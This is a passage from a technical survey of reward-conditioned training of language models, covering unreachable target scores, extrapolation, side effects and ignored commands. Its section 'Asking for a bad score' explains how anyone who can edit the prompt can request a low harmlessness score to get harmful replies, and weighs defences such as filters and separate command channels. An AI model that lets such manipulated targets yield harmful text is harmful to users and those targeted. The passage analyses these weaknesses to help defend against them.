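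This shows that a value-based method can beat return conditioning in a dialogue of many turns, but not why. The single-step method averages over past results but does not pass values back from one step to the next, so luck should affect it less, but it should still be unable to stitch. Its score of −5.91 closes about two thirds of the gap between the decision transformer and ILQL. This suggests that chance is a bigger problem than the inability to stitch, but the methods also differ in how they generate text, and noise hurt the single-step method badly on Reddit.

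Some stronger claims about conversations still rest on control tasks, including the claims that more data do not help against luck and that the decision transformer fails completely to combine two paths. Snell and colleagues' models were only as large as the smallest GPT-2, and a larger model may be better at recognising that two conversations have reached the same point.

A more direct test of stitching used Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a word and learns after each one which letters are right. The data mixed games by a strong player, a moderate one and one that opened like the strong player but then played badly. The bad games lowered the average result of the strong opening, so the single-step method favored the moderate player's opening, whereas ILQL favored the strong one. A model conditioned on the highest return might also have copied the strong player,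 whose complete games were in the data. A real test of stitching would have to leave those games out.

*LMRL Gym* (2023) is a set of tasks for language models that act over many turns. It compares imitation, filtering, ILQL, PPO and a method that predicts the remaining return without dynamic programming. Including this last method makes it possible to separate the benefit of estimating values from the benefit of using values later in a conversation to update earlier ones. The standard comparison has no return-conditioned model, so filtering is the closest substitute.

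## Unreachable, ignored and misused target scores in language models

A target score can fail even when the reward model is accurate and the conversation lasts one turn. There may be no reply that earns that score, the number may have little effect on the model's reply, or a user may deliberately ask for a bad score. All three problems were already possible in control tasks, but the worst result of a low target there was the crash of a simulated spacecraft.

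### Requesting the maximum on every reward

When a user weights two rewards equally, the usual rule in *Rewards-in-Context* sets both target scores to 4.0, four standard deviations above the average reply. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one reply in 32,000 reaches 4.0 on a single reward, so the 160,000 offline training examples would include about five. If the rewards are also independent, about one reply in a billion reaches 4.0 on both. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, which makes such replies even rarer. Yang and colleagues plotted the scores in their dialogue data and found most in the centre and few near the Pareto front. In the coverage theorem for control tasks, α is then effectively zero, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

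The model can still respond by combining what it learned about each number separately. This works if the two qualities are compatible, as in the wasps' nest instructions, which include protective clothing. Other questions have no answer that is both fully helpful and harmless. When the user wanted a bank job under a fake identity, equal weights led the model to describe an ordinary application, with proof of identity and a CV. In a conversation about pranks, the same weights produced a muddled reply that apologised, praised a crude joke and said goodbye.

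The model may also treat 4.0 simply as "high", since the rule with p = 2 gave a very similar front with targets of only 1.7 on both rewards. Under the same assumptions, about 300 of the 160,000 examples would reach both targets.

Both rules calculate the targets from the weights alone, so every question gets the same targets. Yang and colleagues leave context-dependent targets to future work. Lee and colleagues' Atari model already did something similar by predicting which returns were possible in its current situation.

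Online rounds partly fix the problem, because each new reply becomes an example of the scores it actually received. But there will be no example for a request of 4.0 and 4.0 until some reply receives both scores. More rounds won't help if the model never writes such a reply or if none exists.

### Measurements outside the trained range

In *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) trained models on a limited range of control values, such as sentence lengths below 10, and then asked for values outside it. They tested length, sentiment and the amount of editing. Models extrapolated best when the value entered the network as a plain number, and poorly with the other input methods. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, also extrapolated better than transformers. The decision transformer takes its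 return as a plain number, but *Rewards-in-Context* uses a transformer and writes its scores in digits.

Two years later, Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested target scores written in a model's input in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*. They used restaurant and business reviews with sentiment scores from 1 to 5, and trained a small language model, T5-Base, to rewrite a review to match the score in its input. The training used only scores between 2 and 4. For targets above the midpoint, a rewrite succeeded if it scored higher than the target, and for targets below the midpoint, if it scored lower. A separate model trained on the full range scored the rewrites.

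Their own method leaves out the target score and trains an editor on pairs of similar reviews with a token for "increase" or "decrease". The editor is then applied ten times in a row. Adding an adverb such as "very" strengthens praise at any level, so small edits may carry over to scores that the editor never saw. In one version, a scorer trained only on the middle range picks the best of five candidates after each edit.

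| Method | Success with targets of 2.5 and 3.5 | Success with targets of 1.5 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 31.0% | 5.6% |
| Target score in the input | 77.3% | 21.5% |
| Repeated edits, no scorer | 94.7% | 37.6% |
| Repeated edits with scorer | 92.1% | 61.0% |

The model with the target score did much worse outside the range but still beat random edits, so it extrapolated to some extent. Part of the drop occurred because extreme scores are harder to reach by any method, as the random edits show. Padmakumar and colleagues also point out that they trained this model on pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.4 but tested it on larger changes. Training on pairs with larger differences might have helped, but they had none.

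Repeated edits resemble RECAP's "better than usual" commands, since both aim for an improvement instead of a particular level. The method also has limits. When Padmakumar and colleagues used it to design more stable proteins, 36.1 per cent of the designs passed the first target beyond the training range, 9.8 per cent the second and 1.9 per cent the third.

*Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) found a similar limit without any prompt. It mixes the parameters of two fine-tuned models, where a setting of 0 gives one model and 1 gives the other. Settings between about −1 and 2 were stable, but outside that range the measured qualities of the text changed unpredictably. Hu's chatbot likewise worked with a target of 5.0 but not with −5.0. Going modestly beyond the data can therefore work, but nobody can tell in advance how far is safe.

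Prompting language models with reward scores has a weakness inherited from return-conditioned reinforcement learning, which is that some target scores have too few training examples. Using several scores in a prompt makes this worse, because each added reward leaves fewer examples of each combination. Quark avoided the problem by dividing its examples into equal-sized reward bands.

### Does the obtained score follow the requested one?

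Yang and colleagues trained a model on a single reward and plotted the scores it obtained against the scores they requested. The two were positively correlated, but, as in control tasks, errors can be large despite a positive correlation. For prompts with two or three rewards, they plotted the obtained scores for each setting of the weights. Those plots show the trade-off between rewards but not how far each reply fell from its targets.

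The same target can also be easy to reach for one question and hard for another. *InfAlign* (2024) tested a reward model for helpfulness on ten prompts with 100 replies each. Perfectly calibrated scores would match each reply's rank among the replies to the same prompt. For most prompts, the scores clearly deviated from these ranks, and the size of the deviation varied between prompts. Suppose the replies to one question average 0.0 and those to another average 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A target of 1.0 then corresponds to one of the best 2 or 3 per cent of replies to the first question and an average reply to the second. Rescaling the scores over the whole dataset, as *Rewards-in-Context* does, does not remove this difference.

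Language models can learn to follow a number, at least roughly. *e1* (2025) used a reward function to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to adjust its reasoning to an effort number in the prompt. Higher numbers led to longer and more accurate answers overall, even when the prompt called the number "points". Effort is easier to follow than a reward, however, because the model can just write more.

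### Side effects on other qualities

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of requested and obtained text. It used ordinary language models with no training on scores, and the requests were in words, such as "make this slightly more formal". Simple formulas measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each.

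They split the error into two parts. For example, a user might want to raise a text's difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and keep its formality at 0.4, but the model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.7.

- The **steering error** is the distance between the requested and obtained points, √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36.
- **Miscalibration** is the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change, 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Returning the text unchanged gives 1.
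- **Orthogonality** measures side effects, as the unwanted change divided by the total change. Here it is 0.3 / 0.36, or about 0.83.

Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so most of the change was not in the requested direction. Larger models in the Llama 3 family came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. When a request mentioned only difficulty, the text also became more formal. Requests for harder but less formal text, which went against this pattern, had a steering error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it. Telling the model to change nothing else did not solve the problem.

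Suitable replies did exist. The best of four attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model had a median error of 0.404, lower than that of a single attempt by GPT-4.1. But doubling the number of attempts never lowered the error by more than 0.031, so very good replies were rare.

Chang and colleagues then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. They tested it only on difficulty and formality, requesting one change at a time. The table shows averages.

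| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Penalised for miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Penalised for side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Penalised for the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The original model had few side effects here partly because it changed the text so little. In 13 per cent of cases, it copied the text word for word. Training on the whole error made the model much better at the requested change but slightly increased side effects.

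Chang and colleagues also conclude that training helped the model control the two qualities independently, because the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual pattern and requests that go against it fell from 0.114 to 0.005. But the gap closed mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for the easier requests, which follow the pattern. Side effects for requests against the pattern fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

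These results do not apply directly to models trained on scores. If the prompt contains targets for both difficulty and formality, a perfectly trained model would meet both whenever the data contain such texts. Side effects would then appear in qualities the prompt leaves out. For example, a model asked for high helpfulness will write longer replies if the helpful replies in its data are longer. Directional Preference Alignment addressed this effect by adding a weight for verbosity.

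### UC-MOA's symbolic tokens

To a language model, a score is a string of digits. "1.9" and "2.0" are neighbours as numbers but share no digit, whereas "2.0" and "2.9" begin alike. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, argue that models often fail to make such fine distinctions, and that *Rewards-in-Context* therefore depends on a weak ability. They replace the scores with a symbol for the kind of trade-off a reply represents:

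1. They train ten small networks, called utility functions, each of which turns a reply's reward scores into one number. Raising any reward always raises that number, and training pushes the ten functions to value trade-offs differently.
2. Each function ranks every reply in the dataset. A reply's label is the function under which it has the highest percentile. A reply that beats 80 per cent of the others under function 3 and fewer under all the rest gets the label 3.
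3. The language model trains on each question with its label, followed by the reply. In online rounds, it writes new replies, which get new labels, and the program keeps only the high-ranking ones.
4. A user can give weights, which the program converts into target scores and then into the function that values those scores most. Alternatively, the user rates a few sample replies, and the program picks the function whose values come closest to the ratings.

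The label may still be a written digit, but it works as a name instead of a quantity, so the model does not need to learn that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Any label in the data is also attached to real replies, much like Quark's bands.

However, the label does not show how good a reply is. Even a poor reply has a function that ranks it highest, though it may beat only 20 per cent of the other replies on that function. The quality of the model's replies must therefore come from training on replies that people had preferred and from the selection in the online rounds. The way the label is chosen also differs between training and use. Training compares percentiles, which puts the ten functions on a common scale, but the program compares their raw values when it converts a user's weights. A function with generally high values could therefore be chosen too often.

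Cheng and colleagues tested whether the model follows its labels by requesting the ninth function on the harmlessness and humour task. The replies averaged 0.68 on that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 on the other nine. The test covers only one of the ten labels, and they do not report how replies written for other labels scored on the ninth function. The high score could be partly because that function tends to give higher scores whichever label is requested.

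Cheng and colleagues report that UC-MOA achieves better fronts than *Rewards-in-Context* on all six pairs of rewards, and takes 11.3 GPU hours instead of 20.3 on the assistant task. In a blind comparison, twelve people each judged replies to five prompts that called for humour and useful advice, and preferred UC-MOA's reply in 46 of 60 votes. The significance test treats these votes as independent, although they concern only five pairs of replies. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the symbols, because UC-MOA also changes how replies are grouped and selected. Cheng and colleagues cite other research for their claim about numbers, but they never train the same model on the same information expressed first as symbols and then as scores.

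### Neglected commands in text and control

Language models can learn to ignore a command for the same reason as Srivastava and colleagues' first networks, because a question and the first words of a reply already reveal much about the rest of the reply. In Castillo and colleagues' information-theoretic account, a label can lower the best possible training loss only by the amount of information it adds to what the context already reveals about the text, and the model learns to use the label only from this reduction in loss.

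For a reward score, the difference is tiny. A normally distributed score, rounded to one decimal place as in *Rewards-in-Context*, contains about 5.4 bits of information. The assistant tests used replies of 128 tokens, so this is at most 0.04 bits per token. A second score that correlates with the first adds less information than the first.

The clearest case in text of a model apparently ignoring its target scores is the failure of *Rewards-in-Context* with correlated rewards, though poor coverage may have mattered just as much. With a correlation of 0.60, replies that score 4.0 on the first reward average 2.4 on the second. Weights of 1 and 0 set the targets to 4.0 and −4.0, and the second target is eight standard deviations below the average for such replies.

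Language models trained with the same loss therefore inherit the tendency to ignore commands, but it is less clear how strong that tendency is. Control researchers added gating layers to counter it, whereas *Rewards-in-Context* relies on an ordinary transformer to use the score. Reinforcement learning can also help by directly penalising the gap between what was requested and what the model produced, as Chang's group did.

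### Asking for a bad score

Return-conditioned training also uses poor examples, so anyone who can edit a language model's prompt can use the target score to request harmful text. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could do this, and say that all conditional training methods have the same problem.

A user can request a harmful response without meaning to, because putting all the weight on helpfulness automatically sets a harmlessness target of about −4.0. In one of Yang and colleagues' conversations, a user asks whether a slur for disabled people is ever acceptable as an insult. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model replied that the word was appropriate in some situations. With equal weights it answered no, and with all the weight on harmlessness it replied that it did not understand the question.

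The developer's simplest defence is to set the harmlessness score and remove any score markers from the user's text, but this takes away part of the control the method was meant to offer. A compromise is to fix a minimum for harmlessness and leave the other scores free, but a user who then asks for maximum helpfulness may again request a combination of scores that does not exist. Ordinary wording can still influence the reply, as adversarial prompts did with Korbak's good token. If the developer publishes the model, anyone who runs it can write any score. Quark's developers could delete the tokens for the lowest bands before release, but this would not work for a model that reads scores as numbers such as "−4.0", because it uses the same digits in all other text.

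Removing the poor examples from training would take away the low setting, but Quark's text became much less fluent without its lower bands.

A separate channel, like the encoder in *Steerable by Design*, stops the user's text from rewriting the command, but it requires a second network as large as the one that writes the text, and pretraining from scratch on labelled data. Commands are also harder to state. When Castillo and colleagues translated one-sentence descriptions into the channel's units by matching their wording, the results had a similarity of only 0.03 to commands derived from example texts, where 1 is a perfect match. A learned correction raised this to 0.41. They describe less demanding designs by other groups, including one that transforms the internal vectors of instructions and data so that an existing model can distinguish them. In all these designs, the channel protects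 only against people who cannot write to it.

Yang and colleagues recommend additional checks and filters but did not test any. Rejecting low target scores takes little compute, but it does not stop harmful requests made in plain words. Checking every finished reply covers both cases but requires running another model. If that model is the reward model that labelled the training data, it will miss the harmful replies it overrated during labelling. Castillo and colleagues also cite attacks that repeatedly get past trained classifiers.

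Filters block harmless replies too. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful replies but also blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it blocks 95 harmful ones, lets 5 harmful ones through and blocks 999 harmless ones.
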